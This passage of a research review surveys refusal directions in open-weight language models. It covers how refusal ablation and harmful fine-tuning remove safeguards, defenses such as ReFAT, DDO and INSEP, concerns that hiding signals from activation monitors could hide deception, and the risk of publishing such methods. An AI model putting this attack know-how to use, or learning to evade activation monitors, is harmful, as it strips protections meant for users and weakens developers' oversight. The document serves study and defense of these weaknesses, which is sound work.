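Joad and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

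Despite these differences, adding any of the directions to the activations had much the same effect. Gemma refused 92–100% of requests that it should have refused and 93–100% of harmless ones. Only the style of refusal changed. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues compare refusal to a single control knob that many directions can turn. Their analysis with a sparse autoencoder suggested that the directions have similar effects because they share a core set of features. The directions also use other features that are specific to a topic or style.

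At these strengths the model refuses almost everything, and any two directions that can make it do so will score alike, so the similarity is less striking. Tests at lower strengths showed a similar trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals, which is better evidence that refusal has a single control. The directions differed more when they were removed. In Gemma, removing a direction from any single category stopped no more than about 14% of refusals across all 11 categories, while removing a direction that reflected all of them stopped 81%.

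So the two studies mostly agree. Refusal has a large shared component, which explains why one direction can have such a strong effect, but it also has parts that one direction does not capture. A cosine of 0.5 supports both statements, since identical directions have a cosine of 1 and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to zero.

### A bottleneck without an exclusive region

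Arditi and colleagues studied activations in a fixed model and found a direction that refusals depend on. Ponkshe and colleagues mainly studied changes to weights and found no directions that only safety training uses. Both findings can be true of the same model, even though they seem to conflict, because activations and weight changes are different objects.

To see how, suppose a layer receives an input z, multiplies it by W, and sends a refusal signal along a direction s of length one. The strength of the signal is

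r = s·(Wz)

Removing s from the layer's output brings r to zero, so s is a bottleneck. Suppose training changes W by −c·sqᵀ, where q is some direction in the input and c is a number. The signal then changes by −c(q·z). For any q that isn't perpendicular to z, some value of c cancels the signal. A huge number of different weight changes can therefore cancel the signal along this one direction in the activations.

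Similarly, Lu and colleagues found in practice that harmful fine-tuning restored harmful behavior in every trial, even when it could change each weight matrix in response to only one randomly chosen input direction.

A developer could block all the changes in this example by removing s from the output of the update. But later layers could then learn to ignore or override the signal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report evidence that fine-tuning has this effect. They trained aligned models on 100 harmless examples, and attack success rose from near zero to as high as 85.7%. The same amount of training reduced accuracy on science questions by only about 10%. Inside a fine-tuned model, the signal in favor of refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal in favor of complying grew more and outweighed it. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal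 phrase halved attack success without changing the weights, which suggests that the model still recognized harmful requests.

Guo, Chen and colleagues also measured curvature, or how sharply the model's outputs respond to small weight changes. On average, the top direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. Refusals therefore depend on fewer directions than science questions do, but those directions are not used only for refusals.

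The word "safety" also covers more than one process. *HARC* (2026) finds separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing. In Llama-3.1-8B, they are closely coupled in the middle layers and most separate in the late ones, so a model can recognize harm and still answer. Studies of weight updates, harm recognition and refusals may all use the word "safety" but measure different things.

### Why removal may be easier than protection

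If refusals depend on a bottleneck but safety has no subspace of its own, that would explain why refusals are easier to remove than to protect. Removing them takes only one effective change, while protecting them means blocking every such change. This is an inference from several studies, and no experiment has yet compared the two tasks directly on equal terms.

The freezing test by Wei and colleagues is consistent with this, since fine-tuning defeated refusals even with the most important safety weights frozen. Lu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by constraining harmful training in several ways. When they kept the weights close to the original model, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73% between steps 60 and 600, although the distance from the original hardly changed. When they limited the change in internal activations, harmful answers rose from 12% to 59% at a nearly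 constant distance. Holding one layer's activations in place also failed to prevent harmful answers at every layer they tried before the last. Even at layer 30 of 32, 55.9% of answers were harmful, presumably because the two remaining layers were enough to rebuild the behavior.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a mathematical reason why training can reach safety directions that it initially avoids. A model with two weights, a and s, shows the idea. Suppose that both start at zero, that safety depends only on s, and that the loss on a new task is

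L = −a − as

Gradient descent increases a at a rate of 1 + s and s at a rate of a. At first a is zero, so s does not move and training looks safe. But as a grows, s grows too. After a short time t, a is about t and s is about t²/2. If the damage to safety is s², it grows as t⁴/4, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training whenever safety depends on a few sensitive directions and the new task's loss curves toward them in this way. Their tests on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. When all the weights were trained, overlap with these directions also separated most of the dangerous training sets from the safe ones, but it did not with LoRA.

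The proof covers training that starts at right angles to the safety directions and then continues without constraint, so it doesn't rule out methods that project every update. Those methods can prevent any movement into the original subspace. The remaining danger is that the sensitive directions change as the model learns, which is why Springer and colleagues argue for updating the projection during training.

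Defenders can also cite successes such as LoX and Zhang and colleagues' GuardSpace method. LoX strengthens the top alignment directions, so its results would be surprising if those directions had nothing to do with safety.

Lu and colleagues offer the most direct reply, because their defense guards a bottleneck too. Whatever happens inside a model, its next token depends on the final activation, h. Their method, *safety bottleneck regularization*, adds a penalty for moving h away from its original value h₀ on a few harmful prompts:

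L_total = L_task + λ · average of ‖h − h₀‖²

The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and training sets in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Averaged over four tasks, the penalty reduced harmful answers from 70.7% to 5.7%, and task performance was 78.2% with the penalty and 78.1% without it. Using one harmful prompt in the penalty worked nearly as well as using eight, presumably because harmful prompts lie so close together at the last layer.

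This result weakens the asymmetry, because protection does not have to cover every weight if all routes pass through one place that the developer can monitor. However, the tests used harmful examples from a standard collection, so they give little evidence about whether the method would stop a customer who designs data to get around the penalty. Like GuardSpace, the method works only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it.

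Restoring refusals may be much easier than preserving them. Guo, Chen and colleagues recovered them with a few safety examples. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradients from different refusal examples lie in a small subspace, so a single example gives nearly the same correction as a whole batch. The work of Ponkshe and colleagues might suggest the opposite, but this result concerns the direction of repair in a model that has already lost its refusals. A correction within a small subspace could still use directions that other behaviors use.

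### A test that could decide

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of them from 2023 or 2024. Larger models may organize safety differently. For instance, Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported refusal cones with more dimensions.

A decisive experiment would both remove and protect the same candidate subspaces in a current open-weight model whose developer also publishes the base version, as Ai2 does for OLMo 3. Researchers would estimate one subspace from the alignment difference, one from the layers' responses to harmful prompts and one from activations, and check each on held-out harmful requests. They would delete each subspace and measure what the model loses. They would then fine-tune the intact model on harmless, mixed and harmful data for increasing lengths of time while blocking changes in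 each subspace. The controls would be random subspaces that block an equally large part of the update, and a run that anchors only the final activation.

If safety has its own subspace, blocking changes there should preserve refusals however long training lasts, without hurting performance on the new task, and the random subspaces should do much worse. If refusals have only a bottleneck, deleting it should stop them with little loss of ability. Blocking weight changes should then fail to preserve refusals as training continues, but anchoring the final activation should still preserve them. If safety is as entangled as Ponkshe and colleagues believe, no subspace should preserve more refusals than a random one that reduces learning by the same amount.

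## Can a released model's refusals be made hard to remove?

*Tamper resistance* is the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights. LoX strengthens the top alignment directions before release to help the model resist fine-tuning that would weaken its safeguards. Since 2024, researchers have also designed defenses against refusal ablation, which deletes the refusal direction.

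That deletion works only if an attacker finds the right direction, usually by subtracting average activations, and the model's refusals depend on it. Some defenses make refusals depend less on the direction, while others make the direction harder to find.

### Training refusals to survive the deletion

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, studied *jailbreaks*, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. In the three models they studied, four kinds of jailbreak all shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the activations' missing component along that direction, most of the jailbreaks stopped working. Deleting the direction during training therefore imitates many attacks at once, with little compute.

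Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. For a share p of the harmful requests, it removes the refusal component R from the activations H and trains the model to refuse anyway. The loss to minimize, averaged over the examples, is

L = −p log P(refusal | H − R) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | H) − log P(helpful answer | H)

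where the last term uses the activations from harmless requests. The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every few steps. The finished model runs normally, with nothing removed.

ReFAT lowered the attack success rate after refusal ablation from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. Training on the same data without removing the refusal direction left the rates at 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2%, so much of the benefit came from training the models to refuse with that direction removed. MMLU scores changed by less than one point.

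DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, computes the direction r once, before training, and removes it at random places in the network:

h′ = h − QM(r·h)r

Q is 1 for about half of the layers and 0 for the rest, and M does the same for individual tokens. The direction is therefore missing at unpredictable places, so the model has to learn to rebuild the refusal at any point. Some training answers also begin with 20–25 tokens of harmful text, which teaches the model to stop and refuse partway through.

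DeepRefusal reduced the success rate of refusal ablation from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 78.9% to zero on Gemma-7B. It was much less effective on Llama-2-7B, where the rate fell from 90.4% to 36.9%. Xie and colleagues also varied the probability of removal during training on Llama-3-8B and measured how often the model refused harmless requests, many of which sound harmful. At a probability of 0.3, ablation succeeded 73.5% of the time. At 0.5, it succeeded 3.3% of the time in this test, but the model refused 28.5% of the harmless requests, compared with 20.0% when training removed nothing. At 1, the model refused 49.5% of them.

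The two teams disagree about whether to recompute the direction. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it on Llama-3-8B, as ReFAT does, ablation still succeeded 75.8% of the time. Their training data and tests differed from those of Yu and colleagues, so the results don't show which choice is better, but they suggest that the success of this kind of training depends on its details.

*Extended refusal* (Abu Shairah and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write longer refusals that discuss the request and explain why the model won't help. A typical refusal ends within a sentence, and its first few words largely determine the rest. Spreading the decision over many tokens is meant to make it harder to remove by deleting one direction. According to the survey of earlier work in *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the original tests covered three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and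 one kind of attack, and did not compare the method with any other defense.

### Hiding or faking the signal

A second group of defenses interferes with the attacker's search. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, proposes AMRA, which moves the refusal signal to a random direction. Suppose a layer would normally add y to the residual stream, and r is a refusal direction of length one. In the simplest version, AMRA edits the weights so that the layer adds

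y′ = y − (r·y)r + (r·y)a

where a is a random vector, the *alias*. The amount of refusal signal, r·y, is still there, but it now lies along a. Later layers would not recognize it, so AMRA also adjusts the matrices that read from the stream to make them respond roughly as they did before. No fine-tuning is necessary.

Truong measured the results with a refusal score, which is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse. On Llama-3-8B, ablation lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 in the original model and from 10.2 to 7.8 in the AMRA version. This gain was modest, but AMRA reduced capabilities only slightly, lowering MMLU by less than half a point and GSM8K by 1.4 points. The gain was much larger on Gemma-2-9B, where the score after ablation was −1.3 with AMRA and −16.0 without it. However, the score was still negative, which Truong interprets as a sign that the attack partly succeeded, and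 GSM8K accuracy fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong tested only one attack.

Developers have to apply AMRA before they first release a model's weights, because anyone with a copy of the original weights can remove refusals from that copy instead. This applies to every defense that modifies a finished model.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal signal in place and add a larger false one. Their method, DDO, takes over a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each of these neurons measures a, the extent of its input along the refusal direction, and adds

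δ = s·βa²σ(βa)·u

to the residual stream. Here u is a decoy direction perpendicular to the refusal direction, s and β set the strength, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When a is large and positive, σ is close to 1 and the decoy grows with the square of a, so a request with three times as much refusal signal gets a decoy about nine times as large. When a is strongly negative, the decoy almost vanishes. The average difference between harmful and harmless requests then consists mostly of the decoy, and an attacker who deletes that difference deletes mostly u.

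Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how closely the attacker's direction can match the real one. In the simplest case,

overlap ≤ (refusal part of the average difference) / (length of the whole difference)

If the refusal part has length 1 and the whole difference has length 10, the overlap is at most 0.1. Refusals may still not survive, because the activation also has a very large component along the attacker's direction, and deleting it can remove much of the refusal signal even when the overlap is small. DDO therefore chooses its decoys by simulating the attack and minimizing the attack's effect on the model's answers.

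Refusal ablation succeeded on 85.1% of harmful requests to the original Llama-3-8B. Random perpendicular decoys lowered this rate to 72.3%, decoys chosen without the simulated attack lowered it to 43.2%, and the full method lowered it to 1.8%. With the full method, the rate was below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. One run of the method takes about two minutes on a single processor.

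DDO was weaker against more persistent attacks. An automated search over many weight edits succeeded on 18.0% of requests to Llama-3-8B defended with DDO, compared with 88.7% for the undefended model and 1.3% with RepBend. RepBend was the best of the retraining defenses that left the model able to write normally after the attack. An attacker who estimated the direction again after each deletion eventually succeeded on 65% of requests with DDO and 58% with RepBend.

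ReFAT's protection depended heavily on the attack. In the same tests on Llama-3-8B, ordinary ablation succeeded on 4.4% of requests to the ReFAT model, but the automated search succeeded on 85.3%, about the same as with no defense. The ReFAT model also answered fewer harmless XSTest requests than the original, 60.4% compared with 94.8%.

### Making requests inseparable along the refusal direction

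Brugere and colleagues argue that defenses such as ReFAT and DeepRefusal leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart inside the model, so an attacker can estimate the direction again from other requests or at another layer. Their method, INSEP, trains the model to shrink the difference the attacker measures.

Take a group U of harmful requests and a group S of harmless ones. At each layer, let h(x) be the activation at the last token of request x, let r be the refusal direction computed from the two groups and scaled to length one, and let p(x) = h(x)·r be the extent of the activation along it. The *separability* of the groups at layer ℓ is

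d_ℓ = (mean of p over U − mean of p over S)² / (variance of p over U + variance of p over S)

The separability ratio is large when the groups are far apart relative to their spread. If harmful requests average 4 and harmless ones average 0, each with a variance of 1, the ratio is 16/2 = 8. If training lowers the harmful average to 1 and raises both variances to 2, the ratio falls to 1/4 = 0.25, and the groups overlap heavily. The model can't lower the ratio just by shrinking all its activations, because that reduces the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

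INSEP averages the w largest of these values across the layers to get an overall separability, d. A small w concentrates training on the layers where an attacker would do best.

Minimizing d alone would be a poor defense, because the easiest way to make requests inseparable might be to destroy the model's ability to recognize harm. INSEP therefore minimizes

L = λ_d · d(θ)/d(θ₀) + λ_r R + λ_c C + λ_p P

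where θ₀ stands for the weights before training, θ for the current ones, and each λ for the weight of its term. The separability term starts at 1, which keeps it on a similar scale to the other three, the *behavioral terms*:

- R, the refusal term, is the loss on the original model's own refusals of harmful requests.
- C, the compliance term, is the loss on its own answers to harmless requests.
- P, the prefill term, is the loss on refusals when the answer already begins with an agreeable phrase.

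Training omits the cases the original model got wrong, so that the new model doesn't copy those mistakes. Overall, the training makes refusals depend on something other than the direction an attacker would estimate.

At each step, INSEP also trains on the hardest cases. It draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and keeps the 64 of each that are easiest to separate. It then recomputes r for these new groups, as an attacker would after every change to the model. Training changes only a low-rank update, and the original weights stay frozen.

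Brugere and colleagues checked the effect at one layer of Llama-3.2-1B. Before training, a randomly chosen harmful request lay further along the refusal direction than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about the rate expected by chance. Ablation then produced a harm score of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the original model.

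### When low harm means a broken model

To compare INSEP with other defenses, Brugere and colleagues ran seven defenses against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth starts the model's answer with an agreeable phrase. Besides INSEP, ReFAT and AMRA, the defenses were:

- ART, which Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) proposed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* and which simulates refusal ablation during training;
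- representation rerouting, which disrupts the activations that lead to harmful answers;
- latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave well while something disturbs its activations;
- Booster, which is meant to resist harmful fine-tuning.

A classifier scored the harm in each answer, but a low harm score can be misleading. A model that writes gibberish, changes the subject or refuses everything gives no harmful help, so the classifier scores it as safe. The comparison therefore combines harm with measures of whether the model still works:

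composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

*Coherence* is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and *directness* is the share that address the question. Taking the smallest of the three behavioral measures prevents a low refusal rate from making up for incoherent answers. The table shows averages across the models. "Worst attack" replaces average harm with the harm under the most effective attack on each model.

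| Defense | Composite | Composite, worst attack | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 |
| No defense | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 |

AMRA had the second-lowest harm score but the lowest composite score. On Gemma-2-2B its harm score was 0.007, but only 17% of the model's answers addressed the question. LAT reduced Llama-3.2-1B's harm score to 0.003 but also made the model refuse more than 85% of harmless requests.

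INSEP can fail in the same way. When Brugere and colleagues removed its compliance term on Qwen2.5-7B, harm fell under every attack, which would look like an improvement if harm were the only measure. But only 59% of the model's answers were coherent, and the composite score fell from 0.878 to 0.486. Removing the separability term instead lowered the composite score to 0.705.

AMRA's poor result is partly due to its settings. Truong tuned the method separately for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, while Brugere and colleagues used default settings in their main comparison. When they searched 100 settings per method on Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA's composite score rose from 0.416 to 0.743, close to the best result for representation rerouting (0.763). The best INSEP version reached 0.949. But the default settings don't explain all of the damage, because Truong's own tests on Gemma-2-9B also found a large loss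 of ability.

The same search raised the figure for ReFAT only from 0.291 to 0.398. Muhamed and colleagues also found that ReFAT's protection varied widely between models. Ordinary ablation succeeded on none of the requests to Yi-1.5-9B but on 57.6% of those to Mistral-7B. Results from one or two models are therefore a poor guide to how a defense will work on another.

INSEP leads by a large margin, but its inventors designed the score and ran the comparison, which leaves out DeepRefusal, extended refusal and DDO. INSEP also trains specifically against one of the attacks tested, which makes the answer begin with an agreeable phrase. Without that attack, INSEP still ranked first, with a composite of 0.789 against 0.540 for the next best method. Its lowest composite was 0.629, on Mistral-7B, and it made Phi-4 refuse about 22% of harmless requests.

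A more serious limitation is that Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimizes the refusal direction for its effect on the defended model. Their attackers only estimated the direction again on each defended model. The requests they used for this also largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. That may matter less, because harm on Llama-3.2-1B stayed at 0.033 when the attacker used unrelated requests.

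A broader search for the direction did more damage, raising INSEP's worst-case harm on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP against this search lowered the figure to 0.133. However, the defender had to know what kind of search to expect, and can't add this training to a model that is already public.

### Harmful fine-tuning

An attacker can ignore the refusal direction and retrain the model on harmful examples. Brugere and colleagues left harmful fine-tuning out of their main comparison but ran a small test on Llama-3.2-1B. After 100 training steps, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defense. All seven defenses scored within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four scored worse. Muhamed and colleagues assume the attacker does no such training, and Xie and colleagues treat it as a separate problem.

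Other defenses, such as TAR (tampering attack resistance), are designed for this case. At each training step, TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and measures whether the resulting model still prefers refusals. It then adjusts the weights from before the simulated attack to make the model more likely to prefer refusals after the attack. A second loss, on ordinary text, protects the model's general abilities.

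SEAM is intended to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_useful the gradient of the loss on useful ones. SEAM trains the model to minimize

cos(g_harm, g_useful) = (g_harm·g_useful) / (‖g_harm‖ ‖g_useful‖)

At −1 the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so a small training step that makes harmful answers more likely also makes useful ones less likely. An attacker would then have a model that complies with harmful requests but can no longer give useful answers. Capability-preserving editing has the opposite aim.

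In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues reported that simple, well-known attacks involving no fine-tuning could bypass both TAR and SEAM. Neither method's training includes such attacks, so their weakness is the opposite of INSEP's. Kuo and colleagues also found that, on some measures, ART and TAR together resisted both kinds of attack better than either did alone. However, no combination of methods made an attacked model as safe as an unattacked one.

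### The cost to monitoring and research

The average difference that helps an attacker find the refusal direction also helps people understand or supervise a model. Researchers used it to discover the refusal direction, and both AlphaSteer and Wang and colleagues' method for reducing over-refusal rely on such directions. If a developer hides the direction from attackers, these uses may stop working too.

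A defence that creates a false refusal direction could be worse for research than one that leaves no clear direction to find. In several models with DDO, the direction an attacker would estimate in the middle layers was almost perpendicular to the real one. An outside auditor using the same calculation would presumably find the decoy and could draw confident but wrong conclusions about how the model refuses. With INSEP, separate estimates of the direction agreed less than in the original model, so an auditor would at least have a warning.

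A longer-term concern is that training a model to hide a signal from a simple measurement of its activations teaches it to behave in ways that measurement can't detect. This is deliberate and fairly harmless for refusals, but developers might also want to check activations for signs of deception, and would not want similar training to hide them. None of these studies tested whether the effect spreads to other traits.

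The best evidence against the concern is INSEP's own result on the defended Llama-3.2-1B. The usual refusal direction no longer separated harmful from harmless requests, but another linear measurement still ranked them correctly 99.9% of the time. Deleting the direction this measurement uses did not restore harmful answers (the harm score was 0.036). A monitor can therefore still recognize harmful requests in a model whose refusals are hard to remove, if it uses a measurement other than the usual refusal direction.

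That answers only part of the concern. Brugere and colleagues found that the second direction already separated the two kinds of request at the first layer of the original model, before the model had done any processing related to refusals. They conclude that this direction tracks the content of the request. A monitor using it could detect that a request is about poison, for example, but not whether the model is about to refuse. They also tested only one small model.

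The conflict depends on the defense. ReFAT and DeepRefusal, for example, aren't designed to hide the refusal signal. A developer who uses INSEP or DDO can keep the original model for research, though findings about the original's refusals may not apply to the released version. The conflict would affect independent researchers most, because they usually have only the released version.

Another drawback of resistant refusals is that mistaken ones may also be hard to remove. The XSTest results for ReFAT and the over-refusal results for DeepRefusal suggest that a hardened model may make more mistaken refusals, and a user who tries to correct them will face the same obstacles as an attacker. Yu and colleagues also warn that an operator could use this kind of training to suppress any content it dislikes, harmful or not.

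### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Every defense described so far leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and tries to keep people from reaching it. Kuo and colleagues conclude that truly robust safety in open-weight models will require removing the knowledge itself. One way is to filter dangerous material out of the pre-training text. If somebody later removes the model's refusals, it will comply with harmful requests but have less of the dangerous knowledge needed to answer them.

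In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about such threats, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses had withstood.

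This attack is far longer than the 100 steps that overcame INSEP, but *Deep Ignorance* mainly measured whether a model had the knowledge to give harmful answers, whereas INSEP's test measured whether it would give them. An attacker who fine-tunes an ordinary model only has to stop it from refusing, but has to teach a filtered model the subject, which takes suitable training material and much more computing.

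Filtering also has limits. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could supply some of what the filter had removed. A more capable model might also work out missing facts from related ones, which tests on models of this size can't rule out. Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so it can't help with a finished model, whereas DDO can be applied to one in minutes.

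Filtering also doesn't suit every kind of harm. It works best when the harm depends on specialized knowledge that developers can identify and the model can do without. Writing a fraudulent email or a threatening message takes mostly ordinary language skills, which no developer would remove. The model still needs to refuse those requests, and an attacker can still try to remove the refusals.

For specialized knowledge, though, filtering avoids the conflict with research because it doesn't depend on hiding the refusal direction. Researchers can still find and study the direction, and an attacker gains less by deleting it.

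## How much risk does publishing the method add?

Removing a model's refusals takes a copy of its weights and a method that works. Researchers have described several such methods in detail, including refusal ablation. How much harm these descriptions do depends on what people could have done without them. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to what was already possible. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied this idea to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), comparing them with existing technology like web search.

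### Two baselines

For a release of weights, the baseline is a world in which people have search engines, older open-weight models, and chatbots that companies run behind filters. For a new way of removing refusals, the baseline is different, because the weights are already public and people can already fine-tune them on harmful examples. If R stands for expected harm,

risk added by the weights = R(weights + known methods) − R(no weights)

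risk added by the method = R(weights + known methods + new method) − R(weights + known methods)

A model's weights can pose a large risk even when publishing the method adds almost none. The added risk depends largely on whether people share modified models. Suppose 1,000 people want an unrestricted version of a model, 50 of them could make one by fine-tuning, and 300 could make one with an easier method. If everybody works alone, publishing the easier method gives 250 more people an unrestricted model. But if one of the original 50 uploads a copy that the others can run, all 1,000 can have one even if the easier method is never published.

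People often share unrestricted copies of models, but not of every model. Somebody has to modify each new model, and a poorly modified copy may not be much use. An easier method could still add risk by helping people release better unrestricted copies of more models, sooner.

### Why researchers published

Wei and colleagues, who deleted safety-related parts of Llama-2 with little loss of measured ability, gave three reasons for publishing. Meta had already released Llama-2's base version, which has no safeguards, so they saw no added risk in experiments on the chat version. They also argued that their method didn't make removing refusals much cheaper, since fine-tuning could already do so at low cost. They hoped that explaining the weakness would help developers build safeguards that are harder to isolate and remove.

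When Arditi and colleagues announced the refusal direction in April 2024, they also pointed to cheap fine-tuning and wrote that they did not believe their edit introduced any new risks.

By 2026, Brugere and colleagues could argue that they were measuring an existing threat, since software that automates refusal ablation was already in circulation. It was harder to decide whether to report that several published defenses give little or no protection on some models, because this could help an attacker choose a target. They concluded that keeping quiet would leave people relying on defenses that don't work. They published the results but withheld the defended models, the attacked models and the harmful prompts they had rewritten for training. They quote only one harmful answer, about stealing ornaments from a neighbor's lawn, and they cut it short.

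FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, made a different choice about what to publish. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) released software that removes a model's safeguards and measures the effect. They also published a set of dangerous questions for testing models, but not the answers. In its summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI argues that standardized attacks pushed researchers to make image-recognition systems more robust, and hopes its software will do the same for open-weight language models.

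### Do the reasons hold for newer models?

The argument from base models applies only when a developer releases the base model. Anyone who wants OLMo 3 without safety training can start from its base version, but people have no such alternative when a developer releases only the finished chat model.

A base model is also a poor substitute for a chat model with its refusals removed, because it hasn't had the post-training that taught the chat model to follow instructions well. The more a developer improves a model in post-training, the weaker the argument that publishing the method adds little risk because the base model was already available.

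The claim that fine-tuning was already cheap is well supported. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another team needed about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had refused.

But besides paying for computing, somebody who fine-tunes a model to comply has to find or write suitable examples, run the training, and check that the model still works afterward. Refusal ablation needs no training and no examples of harmful answers. It also seems to damage the model less. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models by fine-tuning, the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. After refusal ablation, quality was about the same as before.

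Refusal ablation is sometimes less practical than fine-tuning. With their hardware, Dombrowski and colleagues could fine-tune a compressed version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model but could not apply refusal ablation to it.

The hope that publication would help defenders has partly come true. Defenses such as ReFAT and INSEP build on the published refusal direction, and researchers have used such directions to reduce over-refusal. Developers may have been slower to respond. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological and nuclear risks but did not publish its methods or results, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations.

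Timing also favors the attacker, because a new way of removing refusals works even on copies that people downloaded years ago.

### Unexpected demand

Neel Nanda, who supervised and co-wrote the 2024 refusal study, initially doubted that the edit was a major improvement on fine-tuning. He thought publication was clearly acceptable because anyone who cared enough to remove a model's refusals could already do it, and one such person could supply everyone else, as in the example above where one of the 50 uploads a copy.

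Nanda later said that this underestimated demand, and noted that Hugging Face listed more than 2,000 models modified with versions of the technique. Nanda guesses that people chose it because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because others had written good software and tutorials for it. These advantages matter most to hobbyists with little computing power. Nanda still thinks that unrestricted open-weight models would have been available anyway and that the paper made no big difference.

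The history of uploads is consistent with this view but can't confirm it. Sokhansanj found that the number of modified models on Hugging Face began to grow faster in mid-2023, after the release of Llama 2 and before anyone had published the refusal direction. The largest increase came in the second half of 2024, soon after publication. However, Sokhansanj links the increases to new open-weight models, which gave people more to modify.

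In May 2026, NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that models modified by refusal ablation outnumbered models stripped of their safeguards in other ways. The finding comes from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. An executive at an AI security company told NPR that work once suited to a senior data scientist now takes a laptop that costs about $400.

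The popularity of refusal ablation alone doesn't show how much risk its publication added, because its users might otherwise have fine-tuned the same models to remove refusals. If many of them would have given up instead, publication increased the number of modified models. Nobody can observe how many would exist without the 2024 paper, but the method greatly reduced the effort required, so some increase is likely.

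### Counting modified models

Published counts of modified models use different criteria. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), in the magazine *Transformer*, reported more than 6,500 in July 2026, based on three labels that uploaders use for models without safeguards. Sokhansanj searched for a much longer list of terms, including "role-play", so Sokhansanj's total probably includes many models not modified by refusal ablation.

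| Source | Date of count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 2024 | Models modified by refusal ablation | About 600 |
| Sokhansanj | September 9, 2025 | Repositories matching a broad list of terms | 8,608 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models modified by refusal ablation | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

The two NPR figures suggest roughly tenfold growth in about two years. The 2025 search was broader, so the drop from 8,608 to 6,500 doesn't mean that modified models became less common.

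All of these figures count uploads, so they can overstate the number of distinct models. Many uploaders convert existing models into formats for different hardware, and each conversion can have its own repository. In Sokhansanj's data, one account hosted 1,593 repositories, or 18.5% of the total. More than half of all repositories contained files in a format designed for consumer hardware.

The 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not counting 837 for which no figure was available. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. The modified models made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time.

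Downloads were also highly concentrated. The top five of 1,303 accounts received 60.6% of downloads, and the top 20 received 85.8%. Most of the leading accounts appeared to belong to individuals or small groups. A few people with the skill and patience to modify or convert models can therefore supply a very large audience, much as Nanda originally assumed, and most of that audience never has to learn the method.

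### From downloads to harm

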